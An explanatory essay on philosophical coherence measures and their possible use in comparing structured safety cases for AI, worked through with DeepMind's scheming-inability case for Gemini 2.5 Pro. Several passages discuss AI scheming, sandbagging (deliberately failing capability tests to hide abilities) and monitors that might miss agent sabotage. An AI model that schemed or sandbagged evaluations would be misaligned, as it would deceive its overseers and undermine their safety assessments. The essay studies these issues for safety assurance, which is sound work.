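# Coherence measures for comparing structured safety arguments for AI systems

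## What is a structured safety argument, and what does it mean for one to cohere?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, railways and oil platforms, and since about 2024 AI companies and research institutes have been adapting the format to large general-purpose models. In the theory of knowledge, coherence is the degree to which claims support or agree with one another, and some philosophers have proposed formulas that express it as a number. Such a number might help someone compare two safety cases. No published work appears to have tried this on an AI system, so any answer has to combine results from philosophy with documents that engineers wrote for other purposes.

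### The parts of a safety case

*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) traces the format to the British nuclear industry in 1965, where it began in response to the Windscale fire of 1957. Other British industries adopted it after their own disasters, including offshore oil after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. The idea was that a regulator sets the goal and the operator, who knows the plant better, has to argue that the plant meets it.

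The conclusion of a structured safety argument is its top-level claim, for instance that a given model will not cause severe harm when a company's own staff use it. Nobody can test a claim like that directly, so the author breaks it into subclaims, and those into smaller ones, until each is narrow enough for a test result or an expert's judgement to support or undermine it. Each division into subclaims needs its own justification, because the subclaims can all be true and the claim above them still false if the author forgot something. A defeater is a reason to doubt any part of the argument, whether a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the reasoning.

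Two notations are common for drawing safety arguments: Claims–Arguments–Evidence (CAE) and Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a CAE claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of some object, an argument as the rule that connects subclaims or evidence to the claim, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts. GSN has much the same parts under other names. Claims are goals, reasoning steps are strategies, and items of evidence are solutions, with further symbols for context and assumptions. Authors sometimes skip parts. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises one template for AI cyber risk because it puts evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

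AI systems fit the format awkwardly. Designers of an aircraft control system specify its behaviour in advance and then check it against the specification. An AI developer finds out what a model can do after training it, and often has no agreed correct answers to score it against, as Lee and colleagues point out. Much of an AI safety case therefore rests on indirect tests of the properties that matter.

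### A real example: DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for the model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. A team of six outside reviewers then spent about four person-months on it. Their account, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), gives this structure:

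- The top-level claim is that the model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by covertly pursuing misaligned objectives.
- The first branch is a threat model: to cause such harm, a misaligned AI would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and what setting it is running in). DeepMind cites the research literature and its own threat modelling.
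- The second branch is that the model lacks at least one of the two abilities. DeepMind cites evaluations on proxy tasks.

Let H stand for "the model can cause severe harm by scheming", S for "it has the stealth needed to do so" and W for "it has the awareness needed to do so". The first premise is that if H is true, S and W are both true. The second is that at least one of S and W is false. It follows that H is false.

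That inference is valid, meaning the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. A claim is true if it fits the world, and a valid argument can have false premises. A sound argument is valid and has true premises. Safety assessors also require that the evidence adequately support those premises.

The reviewers objected to the argument's form (undefined terms, missing justifications for steps, defeaters left open), but their most interesting objection is to a premise. The threat model includes the subclaim that humans subject to default oversight cannot cause severe harm, from which DeepMind infers that an AI under comparable oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers give two counterexamples in which people caused severe harm without any stealth. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed 8.5 million Windows machines and cost an estimated $2 billion or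 more in the UK alone. In August 2012, an erroneous software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

It is unclear how much the CrowdStrike and Knight Capital examples weaken DeepMind's subclaim. DeepMind's paper did not define severe harm, so the reviewers set a threshold of losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. Only CrowdStrike passes that threshold, and both incidents were accidents. DeepMind could restrict its subclaim to deliberate sabotage so that neither example would refute it, but the restricted version would still need more support than the brief analogy with human employees that the reviewers found.

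### Who uses safety cases in late 2026

In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) proposed safety cases as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research agenda in 2024, as Feakins and colleagues record. Researchers at the institute have since written sketches and templates for particular kinds of argument.

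OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation will be hard. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers should review each case, and any of them could veto the run. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment.

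By 18 November, according to OpenAI, the aspiration had become a process. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the procedures it has introduced and describes a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have since proposed that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model is about to pass a set capability limit. A safety case would be an obvious way to do that, though InfoCom's article does not mention one.

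Outsiders can inspect little of this. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that a company that wants to build a product on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently provide one. Even for the DeepMind case, the external reviewers could not tell whether it had played any part in the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. Habli and colleagues, who favour safety cases, also acknowledge an older doubt: critics have found no robust evidence that safety cases are effective as a regulatory approach, and industries adopt them largely because they look sensible.

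### The probabilities behind a safety case

After weighing the argument and evidence, an assessor can express their confidence in each claim as a probability. Let A and B be two claims from DeepMind's second branch, where A is "the model lacks the stealth" and B is "the model lacks the awareness". The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates for Gemini.

The prior probability of a claim is its probability before new evidence comes in. For example, claims A and B might have prior probabilities P(A) = 0.8 and P(B) = 0.7. Their joint probability, P(A and B), is the probability that both are true, which might be 0.65. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability that B is true if A is true. It equals the joint probability divided by P(A), which here is 0.65 / 0.8, or about 0.81.

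DeepMind's second branch holds if at least one of the two claims holds, which has probability P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 0.85. The top-level claim also depends on the threat model. If the assessor gives the threat model a probability of 0.9, the probability that both branches hold is between 0.75 and 0.85, depending on how the branches are related.

Evidence enters through what philosophers in this field call reports. A report is an item of evidence, such as a test result or an expert's statement, to the effect that a claim is true. Its likelihood ratio, x, is the probability of getting the report if the claim is false, divided by the probability of getting it if the claim is true. A low x means a reliable source. (Many statisticians put the fraction the other way up.) Bayes' theorem then gives the updated probability:

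P(A given the report) = P(A) / [P(A) + x(1 − P(A))]

Suppose a model without the stealth capability would fail DeepMind's stealth tests with probability 0.9, and a model with it would fail with probability 0.3. Then x is 1/3, and a failed test raises A from 0.8 to about 0.92. Suppose instead that a model with the capability would hide it by failing on purpose (sandbagging), so that it also fails with probability 0.9. Then x is 1, and a failed test leaves A at 0.8. The external reviewers objected that DeepMind had not proved the absence of sandbagging, which matters because sandbagging can make a failed test uninformative.

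They declined, though, to put figures on x in their main text because, they wrote, such likelihoods were too subjective, the items of evidence overlapped, and the real disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and would carry over to deployment. They graded the evidence in words instead. The stealth tests moderately confirmed that the model does not robustly show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly confirmed that it lacks such stealth in deployment. The awareness tests received the same grades.

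### Two meanings of "coherence"

Statisticians and decision theorists call a person's probabilities coherent when they obey the axioms of probability. Someone who assigns a probability of 0.8 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.4 to both being true is incoherent in this sense, because the probability that at least one is true would have to be 1.1.

The coherence that matters for comparing arguments is mutual support, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* warns against confusing the two. Probabilities can obey the axioms perfectly while the claims they describe have nothing to do with one another, or pull apart. With P(A) and P(B) fixed at 0.8 and 0.7, the joint probability alone settles how the two claims bear on each other:

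| P(A and B) | P(B given A) | P(at least one true) | Relation between the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.85 | Each makes the other more probable |
| 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.94 | Neither affects the other |
| 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 | Each makes the other less probable |

All three rows obey the axioms. Only the first shows mutual support, and DeepMind's second branch is weakest in that row. Whenever an argument needs only one of two claims to hold, and the probability of each stays the same, greater agreement between them lowers the chance that at least one holds. Similarly, backup systems are most useful when they do not fail together. It therefore matters which claims go into a coherence score and what role they play in the argument.

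Philosophers have defined mutual support more and less strictly. A. C. Ewing, in 1934, required every member of a coherent set to follow logically from the others taken together. Hardly any real set of beliefs meets this standard. One that fails is the set of claims that John was at the scene of a robbery, that he owns the type of gun the robber used and that he banked a large sum the next day. The claims clearly fit together, but no two of them entail the third. C. I. Lewis, in 1946, required only that the rest of the set, taken together, make each member more probable, and the modern measures derive from his idea. Laurence BonJour's 1985 account uses several criteria, including consistency, the number and strength of inferential links and the absence of unexplained anomalies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he says little about how to compare two systems when one has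 more links and the other has fewer anomalies. Counting links also favours larger sets, which would be a drawback for safety cases because they can run very long.

Safety engineers have begun to use the word "coherence" too. In their work on understanding, Barrett and colleagues define it as consistency and mutual support among the elements of an account. But when they test a safety case's internal coherence, they also check whether the argument is valid and sound, which goes well beyond the philosophers' use of the term. They add that an over-polished safety case can be highly coherent because its writers left out awkward facts.

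Coherence depends on what the reports assert, not on how reliable they are. Two witnesses who both name John as the robber agree completely, whether they are careful observers or drunk. Philosophers therefore pair each report with its content, the claim it supports, and define a coherence measure as a function of only the probabilities of the contents and their combinations. The measure does not depend on the likelihood ratios, so two safety cases with the same claims, and the same prior probabilities for them, would get the same coherence score even if one rested on tests with x = 0.1 and the other on worthless tests with x = 1.

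A coherence score can be useful without settling everything. A critic might call the whole enterprise hopeless because of an old objection to coherence theories, that any coherent system of beliefs could have an equally coherent rival that contradicts it. The external reviewers did write three counter-cases against DeepMind's argument. Even so, a company's safety board that has two safety cases for the same decision, and limited time to examine either, would welcome any number that tended to be higher for the better one. Could the board use a coherence score to judge which of the two deserves more trust?

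## How do the main coherence measures work?

C. I. Lewis called a set of claims congruent if each claim is more probable when the others are assumed true. The two illustrative claims about Gemini, that it lacks the stealth to scheme (A) and that it lacks the awareness to do so (B), are congruent. Their joint probability is 0.65, so assuming B raises the probability of A from 0.8 to about 0.93, and assuming A raises the probability of B from 0.7 to about 0.81.

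A pass/fail test is little help to a board comparing two safety cases, because both might pass. The test also passes sets of statements that plainly do not fit together. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, gives the example of a murder in a town where all and only the students like parties and all and only the octogenarians watch birds. The set contains four statements: the suspect is a student, likes parties, is an octogenarian, and watches birds. Suppose there are 1,000 possible suspects, including 100 students and 100 octogenarians, and just one person is both. Any three of the statements make the fourth certain, so the set is congruent. Yet the first two statements fit badly with the last two, since only one student in 100 is an octogenarian, compared with one in ten suspects overall. Each statement passes only because another statement in the set is true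 of exactly the same people.

The joint probability of those four statements is only 0.001, which is a reason to consider joint probability itself as the score, but Olsson rejects it because it can give the same score to statements that agree to different degrees. In Olsson's example, a robbery has ten equally likely suspects. Two witnesses both say that Steve did it. Of two other witnesses, one says it was Steve, Martin or David, and the other says it was Steve, John or James. Each pair of statements has a joint probability of 0.1, because both statements in the pair are true only if Steve did it, yet only the first pair agrees completely.

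Joint probability also favours claims that are individually likely over claims that support each other. Two unrelated claims with a probability of 0.9 each have a joint probability of 0.81, which would put them above A and B at 0.65, even though A and B support each other. If an argument needs all of its claims to be true, the board should want to know their joint probability, but it doesn't measure coherence.

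A coherence measure has to use the joint probability without letting it dominate the score, and there are several ways to do that. Meijs, in *Probabilistic Measures of Coherence*, distinguishes two readings of the common idea that coherent claims "hang together": the claims might raise one another's probability, or the situations in which they are true might largely coincide. Measures of both kinds take the probabilities as given, so the same probabilities produce the same score whether an assessor thinks B is likely given A because one explains the other, because one logically implies the other, or because the two have gone together in past models.

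### Departure from independence

Two claims are independent if the truth of one makes no difference to the probability of the other, in which case their joint probability is the product of their separate probabilities. Tomoji Shogenji's measure, from 1999, compares the actual joint probability with that product:

Shogenji(A, B) = P(A and B) / [P(A) × P(B)]

For more than two claims, the measure divides the probability that all are true by the product of their individual probabilities. A score of 1 is neutral and means the joint probability is what it would be if the claims were independent. Scores above 1 indicate coherence, and scores below 1 indicate incoherence. The minimum is 0, for claims that cannot all be true, and there is no maximum.

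For the two safety claims, the product is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the score is 0.65 / 0.56, or about 1.16. With two claims, the formula equals P(B given A) / P(B), so a score of 1.16 means that learning that either claim is true makes the other 16% more probable.

These two claims could not have scored much higher. Their joint probability cannot exceed that of the less probable claim, 0.7, so their score cannot exceed 0.7 / 0.56 = 1.25. Claims that are already probable have little room to rise. The two witnesses who name Steve score 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. If both had said "Steve, Martin or David", they would have scored 1/0.3, or about 3.3, despite agreeing just as completely. Olsson sees some merit in this, since agreement on a specific story is more striking than agreement on a vague one. In a safety case, a pair of bold claims can therefore outscore a pair of cautious ones even when both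 pairs fit together equally well.

Shogenji's score also depends on the length of the argument. Adding a claim C multiplies the score by P(C given all the earlier claims) / P(C), so the score rises whenever the earlier claims together make the new one more probable. Twenty claims, each made a tenth more probable by the preceding ones, score 1.1 to the power 19, or about 6.1, even though none of the links is strong. Repeating a claim also raises the score. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the score for n reports of the same claim as 1 / P(A)ⁿ⁻¹, and treats the rise with n as a possible merit, because agreement among many witnesses seems more coherent than agreement among few. But a safety case that stated a claim of probability 0.8 in five different wordings would score 2.44, against 1.25 for two. The student-octogenarian set benefits in the same way. Its joint probability of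 0.001 is ten times the product of the four separate probabilities, so it scores 10, well above the neutral value of 1.

Philosophers usually credit Shogenji with publishing the first probabilistic coherence measure. *Carnap's Relevance Measure as a Probabilistic Measure of Coherence* (2017) points out that Rudolf Carnap had already discussed a function based on the same idea in *Logical Foundations of Probability*, though he offered it as a measure of how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis.

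With three or more claims, the formula scores only the set as a whole, so it can miss how smaller groups of claims within the set relate to each other. For example, if three claims each have a probability of 0.5 and any two are true together with probability 0.3, every pair scores 0.3 / 0.25 = 1.2, which means that any two of the claims support each other. But if all three are true together with probability 0.125, the whole set scores 0.125 / (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 1, which is neutral. In 2011, Jonah Schupbach proposed a revision that also takes account of the smaller groups. In this example, the pairs would raise the result above neutral. The revision matters only for sets of three or more claims, because a set of two has no smaller groups to consider.

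### Overlap

The overlap measure, which David Glass and Olsson proposed independently in 2002, divides the same numerator by something else:

Overlap(A, B) = P(A and B) / P(A or B)

Here "or" includes the case in which both are true. For larger sets, the numerator is the probability that all the claims are true and the denominator is the probability that at least one is. The score is 0 for claims that cannot all be true and 1 for claims that are true in exactly the same circumstances. The safety claims score 0.65 / 0.85, or about 0.76, which means that if at least one of them is true, there is a 76% chance that both are.

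The overlap measure handles the robbery well. The two witnesses who name only Steve score 1. The pair who share only Steve's name score 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2, because they list five suspects between them. Two witnesses who both say "Steve, Martin or David" also score 1, because overlap doesn't depend on how specific the shared story is. The student-octogenarian set scores 0.001 / 0.199, about 0.005, and its duplicate statements don't raise the score.

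A card example from Roche (2013), in *Coherence and probability*, shows how much the first two measures can differ. Someone draws a card at random, and the claims are that it is a heart and that it is red. With a normal deck, the joint probability is 0.25 and the probability of a red card is 0.5, so the overlap is 0.5. With a deck in which all 26 red cards are hearts, the two claims are true in exactly the same cases, so the overlap is 1. Shogenji's score is 2 with both decks. In the second deck, a red card is twice as likely to be a heart, but hearts are also twice as common, and the two changes cancel out in his formula.

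Overlap has no agreed neutral point, and it is hard to see how it could have a fixed one. Two independent claims with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7 have an overlap of 0.56 / 0.94, or about 0.60, because both are usually true. Two independent claims with a probability of 0.1 each have an overlap of about 0.05. A score of 0.55 would therefore mean conflict between the two probable claims but strong mutual support between the two improbable ones. To tell from the 0.76 that A and B support each other, one has to know that independence would have given 0.60.

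Background assumptions cause a further difficulty for the overlap measure. Safety cases normally state them, and an author might include one that everybody treats as certain. Adding a certain claim to A and B makes it certain that at least one claim in the set is true, so the denominator becomes 1 and the overlap falls from 0.76 to 0.65. Shogenji's score stays at 1.16 because the new claim multiplies both the numerator and denominator by 1. Two teams could get different overlap scores for the same argument merely because one wrote down an assumption that the other left unstated.

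Under plain overlap, adding claims to a set can also never raise the score. Meijs proposed averaging the overlap of every group of two or more claims within the set. The score can then rise, but never above that of the set's best-scoring pair. Koscholke, Schippers and Stegmann, in *New Hope for Relative Overlap Measures of Coherence*, set out to repair both faults. Their 2019 measure takes every pair of groups with no claim in common, joins the claims in each group into one long claim, finds the overlap between the two long claims, and averages the results. Three claims require six comparisons and four require 25. For a set of two claims, all the versions give the same score, so A and B score 0.76 on each.

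### Average mutual support

A third family of measures stays closest to Lewis's idea. These measures calculate how strongly claims in the set support one another and average the results. Lewis considered only the support that each claim receives from all the others together, while the later measures also count the support that single claims and smaller groups give one another.

For two claims, A and B, the measures average two terms, the support that B gives A and the support that A gives B. Three claims produce twelve terms: six for the support that one claim gives another, three for the support that a pair gives the remaining claim, and three for the support that a single claim gives the other two jointly. A set of n claims has 3ⁿ − 2ⁿ⁺¹ + 1 terms, so four claims need 50. Because the measures divide by the number of terms, a long argument does not score higher simply for having more links.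 The measures in this family differ in how they calculate support.

The simplest choice is the difference measure. The support that evidence e gives a hypothesis h is the amount by which e raises the probability of h:

d(h, e) = P(h given e) − P(h)

B raises the probability of A by 0.929 − 0.8 = 0.129, and A raises the probability of B by 0.8125 − 0.7 = 0.1125. The average is about 0.12. Igor Douven and Wouter Meijs examined three measures of this kind in 2007 and preferred the one that uses differences. Its scores lie strictly between −1 and 1, with 0 as the neutral point. Like Shogenji's measure, it cannot give high scores to claims that were already probable, since nothing can raise a probability of 0.8 by more than 0.2.

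Branden Fitelson's measure, from 2003, uses a different notion of support, which he adapted from one that John Kemeny and Paul Oppenheim had published in 1952. It turns the question round and asks how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

F(h, e) = [P(e given h) − P(e given not-h)] / [P(e given h) + P(e given not-h)]

The denominator keeps the result between −1 and 1. The formula uses the same probabilities as the likelihood ratio x of a report. If the report is replaced with a claim e, x becomes P(e given not-h) / P(e given h), and the formula becomes (1 − x) / (1 + x). If e is equally probable whether or not h is true, x is 1 and the support is 0. If e can be true only when h is true, x is 0 and the support is 1.

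In the first direction, A is the hypothesis and B is the evidence. B has probability 0.8125 if A is true. The probability that A is false is 0.2, and the probability that A is false and B is true is 0.05, so B has probability 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.25 if A is false. The support is (0.8125 − 0.25) / (0.8125 + 0.25), about 0.53. In the other direction, B is the hypothesis and A is the evidence. A has probability 0.929 if B is true and 0.5 if B is false, which gives support of 0.30. The average is 0.41. The two directions differ because A remains fairly probable when B is false, so A is weaker evidence for B than B is for A.

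Fitelson wanted a measure that extends logical consistency to degrees, and he held that logically equivalent claims should get the top score if they could be true. His measure gives them 1 however improbable they are, whereas Shogenji's gives them a higher score the less probable they are. Fitelson published corrections in 2004, and the version in general use adds rules for special cases. Support is 1 if e entails h and e is possible, and −1 if e entails that h is false.

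Roche's own measure defines the support that e gives h as P(h given e), without comparing it to h's starting probability, and again has special rules for entailment. For two claims, the score is the average of the two conditional probabilities, so A and B score (0.929 + 0.8125) / 2, or about 0.87. Scores run from 0 to 1, and Roche takes 0.5 as the natural neutral point. Roche's measure uses what philosophers call absolute support, meaning how high the probability is given the evidence, while the other two measures use incremental support, meaning how much the evidence raises the probability.

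The special rules exist because Shogenji's measure and the difference measure require division by zero when a claim has probability 0. Suppose a safety case contains ten claims that fit together perfectly and an eleventh that is impossible, though nobody has noticed. The set has no Shogenji score and no difference score. Its plain overlap is 0, the same as for two contradictory claims. On Roche's measure it scores about 0.33, which is below his neutral point but still gives some credit for the ten claims that fit. Partial credit may be sensible when a board is choosing the better of two long documents, but the score could mislead a board deciding whether an argument succeeds, because one impossible premise is enough to make the argument fail.

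### Overlap compared with independence

Hartmann and Trpin (2023), in *Why Coherence Matters*, combine the first two ideas. They calculate the overlap of the claims as they are, then the overlap that the same claims would have if they were independent and kept their separate probabilities, and divide one by the other:

Hartmann–Trpin = actual overlap / overlap under independence

For the safety claims, dividing the overlap by the overlap expected if the claims were independent gives 0.765 / 0.596, or about 1.28. As with Shogenji's measure, the minimum is 0, there is no upper limit, and 1 is neutral. The division supplies a baseline, which plain overlap lacks.

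Hartmann and Trpin show that their score equals Shogenji's multiplied by a second fraction. This fraction is the probability that at least one claim would be true if the claims were independent, divided by the actual probability that at least one is true. In the example, it is 0.94 / 0.85, or about 1.11, and multiplying it by Shogenji's 1.16 gives 1.28 when calculated from unrounded values. The second fraction exceeds 1 when the claims tend to be false together more often than they would by chance. If Gemini had the stealth, it would probably have the awareness too, and Hartmann and Trpin's score counts that as part of the fit between the two claims.

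For pairs, the Hartmann–Trpin score and Shogenji's always fall on the same side of 1, but for larger sets they may not. The three claims that supported each other in pairs and scored exactly 1 on Shogenji's measure score about 1.21 on the Hartmann–Trpin measure, because the probability that at least one of them is true is 0.725, compared with 0.875 if they were independent. Hartmann and Trpin regard this kind of result as an advantage, since three claims that support each other in pairs ought to count as coherent.

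Lewis's test supports the opposite view, however. If any two of those three claims are true, the probability of the third drops from 0.5 to about 0.42. The same happens in every set of three claims where each pair is mutually supporting but the Shogenji score for the whole set is neutral, so no such set is congruent. Someone who cares mostly about whether the claims are all true together, as a board would with an argument that needs all three, could reasonably prefer the neutral score.

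Hartmann and Trpin prove that a set of two or three claims always scores above 1 if every group of claims within it is at least as likely to be true together as it would be if the claims were independent, and at least one group is more likely. This does not hold for four claims, and they give a set of four that meets the condition but scores 0.996. They accept this because they doubt that such a strict condition should apply to large sets. Their measure uses only each claim's probability, the probability that all the claims are true, and the probability that all are false, so it takes much less computation than the averaging measures. In *A New Posterior Probability-Based Measure of Coherence* (2024), they have since proposed another measure, which starts from the probabilities of claims after evidence has come in.

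### The safety claims on every scale

The table gives the scores of A and B on all six measures. It also gives the scores for two cases from the discussion of the meanings of coherence. In both cases the separate probabilities are again 0.8 and 0.7, but the joint probability is 0.56 in the first, where the claims are independent, and 0.50 in the second, where each claim makes the other less probable.

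| Measure | Range | Neutral point | Joint 0.65 | Joint 0.56 | Joint 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 0 upwards | 1 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Overlap | 0 to 1 | none | 0.76 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Mean difference support | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Fitelson | −1 to 1 | 0 | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.20 |
| Roche | 0 to 1 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Hartmann–Trpin | 0 upwards | 1 | 1.28 | 1.00 | 0.84 |

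Scores can be compared only within a row, because the measures use different scales. Scores of 0.12 on one scale and 1.28 on another describe the same two claims, so the higher number does not indicate more coherence. All six measures produce the same order within their rows. When the separate probabilities of two claims stay fixed, every measure rises with the joint probability, so the measures can disagree about which of two pairs is more coherent only if the pairs' separate probabilities also differ. Those probabilities will almost always differ between two real safety cases.

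Roche's measure stands out in the last two columns. It gives independent claims a score of 0.75 and claims that undermine each other 0.67, both above its neutral point of 0.5. Two claims can therefore count as coherent merely because each is probable whether or not the other is true. Roche accepts this because he thinks it matters more that the scale runs from incompatibility to mutual entailment than that it tracks whether one claim raises the probability of the other.

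The last column scores lowest on all six measures. It is the best case for DeepMind's second branch, because that branch needs only one of the two claims.

### Adding a third claim

The best-known test for measures on larger sets concerns an animal called Tweety. One source reports that Tweety is a bird, and another that it is a ground-dweller. These claims fit together badly because most birds fly. A third source then reports that Tweety is a penguin, which explains how both claims can be true. Most people would say that the set of three claims is more coherent than the set of two, so a good measure should give the larger set a higher score.

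Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann assigned probabilities to the example in 2003. Tweety has a 0.01 probability of being a ground-dwelling bird, and in that case is certain to be a penguin. The probability is 0.49 that Tweety is a bird that does not live on the ground, 0.49 that Tweety is a ground-dweller but not a bird, and 0.01 that Tweety is neither. Roche calculates the scores for plain overlap, Shogenji's measure and the three support measures. The scores for the two revised overlap measures and for Hartmann–Trpin follow from the same probabilities.

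| Measure | Bird, ground-dweller | Bird, ground-dweller, penguin |
|---|---|---|
| Shogenji | 0.04 | 4.00 |
| Plain overlap | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| Overlap averaged over groups (Meijs) | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| Overlap between groups (Koscholke and colleagues) | 0.010 | 0.18 |
| Mean difference support | −0.48 | 0.26 |
| Fitelson | −0.96 | 0.45 |
| Roche | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Hartmann–Trpin | 0.03 | 3.04 |

Adding the penguin claim leaves plain overlap unchanged, and no choice of probabilities could have made it rise. Hartmann and Trpin explain that adding a claim can never increase the numerator, the probability that all the claims are true, or decrease the denominator, the probability that at least one is true. Here both stay the same because every penguin is a ground-dwelling bird and, in this example, every ground-dwelling bird is a penguin. If there is a very small chance that Tweety is an ostrich,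 adding the penguin claim lowers the overlap. Adding an explanation to resolve a tension in any other argument would also fail to raise its overlap.

In a 2022 book, Olsson still defends the measure, as a measure of agreement. His defence seems fair, since the third source does not bring the first two into closer agreement about the facts, but it narrows what the measure is for.

The measures that do rise do so for different reasons. On Shogenji's measure, adding a claim multiplies the score by the ratio of the claim's probability given the earlier claims to its probability alone. Being a ground-dwelling bird raises the probability of "penguin" from 0.01 to 1, so the score grows a hundredfold, from 0.04 to 4. On Koscholke and colleagues' measure, nearly all of the increase comes from one of the six comparisons, between "penguin" and "ground-dwelling bird", which are true in exactly the same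 cases. The other five stay at 0.02 or below. Roche's measure only just crosses its neutral point, because six of its twelve terms are still 0.02. The other six, in which one part of the story guarantees another, equal 1.

The same pattern occurs in safety cases. For example, a safety case might claim that a model's training data included detailed material on a dangerous pathogen and that the model cannot answer questions about that pathogen. These claims are in tension, so an assessor would suspect that one is wrong or that the model is withholding answers it could give. The author then adds a third claim, that after the main training the developer used an unlearning procedure (further training meant to remove particular knowledge) and it worked. If the probabilities resemble those in the Tweety example, this addition raises every measure in the table except plain overlap, whether or not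 anyone has tested the unlearning, because the measures ignore the reports behind a claim.

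## Why do the measures disagree, and is one of them right?

Two coherence measures can rank the same two pairs of claims in opposite orders when the claims' individual probabilities differ from one pair to the other. Hartmann and Trpin show how this happens with an example about a party.

In the first situation, Mr A attends with probability 0.9. Ms B also wants to go but tends to avoid him, so she attends with probability 0.6 if he does and 0.9 if he doesn't. In the second situation, A attends with probability 0.1. B enjoys his company, so she attends with probability 0.5 if he does and 0.1 if he doesn't. In both situations, one witness reports that A attended and another independently reports that B did. In which situation do the two reports fit together better?

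When B avoids A, both attend with probability 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and at least one attends with probability 0.99, so the overlap is about 0.55. B's overall probability of attending is 0.63, which makes the Shogenji score 0.54 / (0.9 × 0.63), or about 0.95. When B likes A's company, both attend with probability 0.05 and at least one with probability 0.19, so the overlap is only 0.26. But B's overall probability is now 0.14, and the Shogenji score is 0.05 / (0.1 × 0.14), or about 3.57. The other scores follow from the same probabilities:

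| Measure | Neutral point | B avoids A | B likes A's company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | none | 0.55 | 0.26 |
| Roche | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Shogenji | 1 | 0.95 | 3.57 |
| Mean difference support | 0 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Fitelson | 0 | −0.13 | 0.69 |
| Hartmann–Trpin | 1 | 0.93 | 4.25 |

Overlap and Roche's measure, which don't compare the claims with what we would expect if they were independent, are higher when B avoids A. The other four measures are higher when B likes A's company. Hartmann and Trpin think the reports clearly fit better in that case, because if B avoids A, A's presence is a reason to doubt B's.

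The same numbers could describe two safety cases. Suppose an established developer and a start-up each want to deploy an AI agent overseen by an automated monitor. Both arguments need two claims: staff will investigate every alarm (A), and the monitor will raise an alarm at nearly every sabotage attempt (B). The established developer's staff can probably keep up with the alarms, so A has a probability of 0.9. But keeping up suggests that the monitor raises few alarms and may miss sabotage, so B has a probability of 0.6 if A is true and 0.9 if A is false. The start-up has barely begun to build its monitoring, so A has a probability of 0.1. B has a probability of 0.5 if A is true, because investigating every alarm would suggest that the company had finally spent money on monitoring, and 0.1 if A is false.

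A board using Shogenji's measure would rank the start-up's case above the established developer's, 3.57 to 0.95. But the start-up's two claims have only a 5% chance of both being true, compared with 54% for the established developer's.

That doesn't make overlap the right measure. If the established developer's claims were independent, with the same separate probabilities, their overlap would be 0.59 instead of 0.55. The tension between them lowers the score, but it is still higher than the start-up's because the claims are so probable individually. Overlap also doesn't reliably identify the more probable argument. The statements of the two witnesses who both named Steve had an overlap of 1 but a joint probability of only 0.1.

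### Agreement and Dependence

Philosophers have tried to settle such disputes by proposing principles that any good measure should satisfy, but two of the most appealing principles conflict.

Agreement, which goes back to a 2000 paper by Bovens and Olsson, concerns one set of claims under two assignments of probabilities. For any two groups of claims from the set that don't overlap, we can calculate the probability that everything in one group is true given that everything in the other is. If all these probabilities are higher under the first assignment than under the second, the set must get a higher coherence score under the first. With only two claims, A and B, the probabilities are P(A given B) and P(B given A).

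Dependence, which Koscholke and colleagues trace to Fitelson, requires a fixed threshold between coherence and incoherence. A set of independent claims must score at the threshold. A set must score above it if every group of its claims is at least as likely to be true together as it would be if the claims were independent, and at least one group is more likely. It must score below the threshold if no group is more likely and at least one is less likely.

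In the party example, P(A given B) is 0.86 and P(B given A) is 0.6 when B avoids A. When she likes his company, they are 0.36 and 0.5. Both are higher when B avoids A, so Agreement requires a higher score in that case. Dependence requires a lower one, because the pair is below the threshold when B avoids A and above it when she likes his company, so no measure can satisfy both principles.

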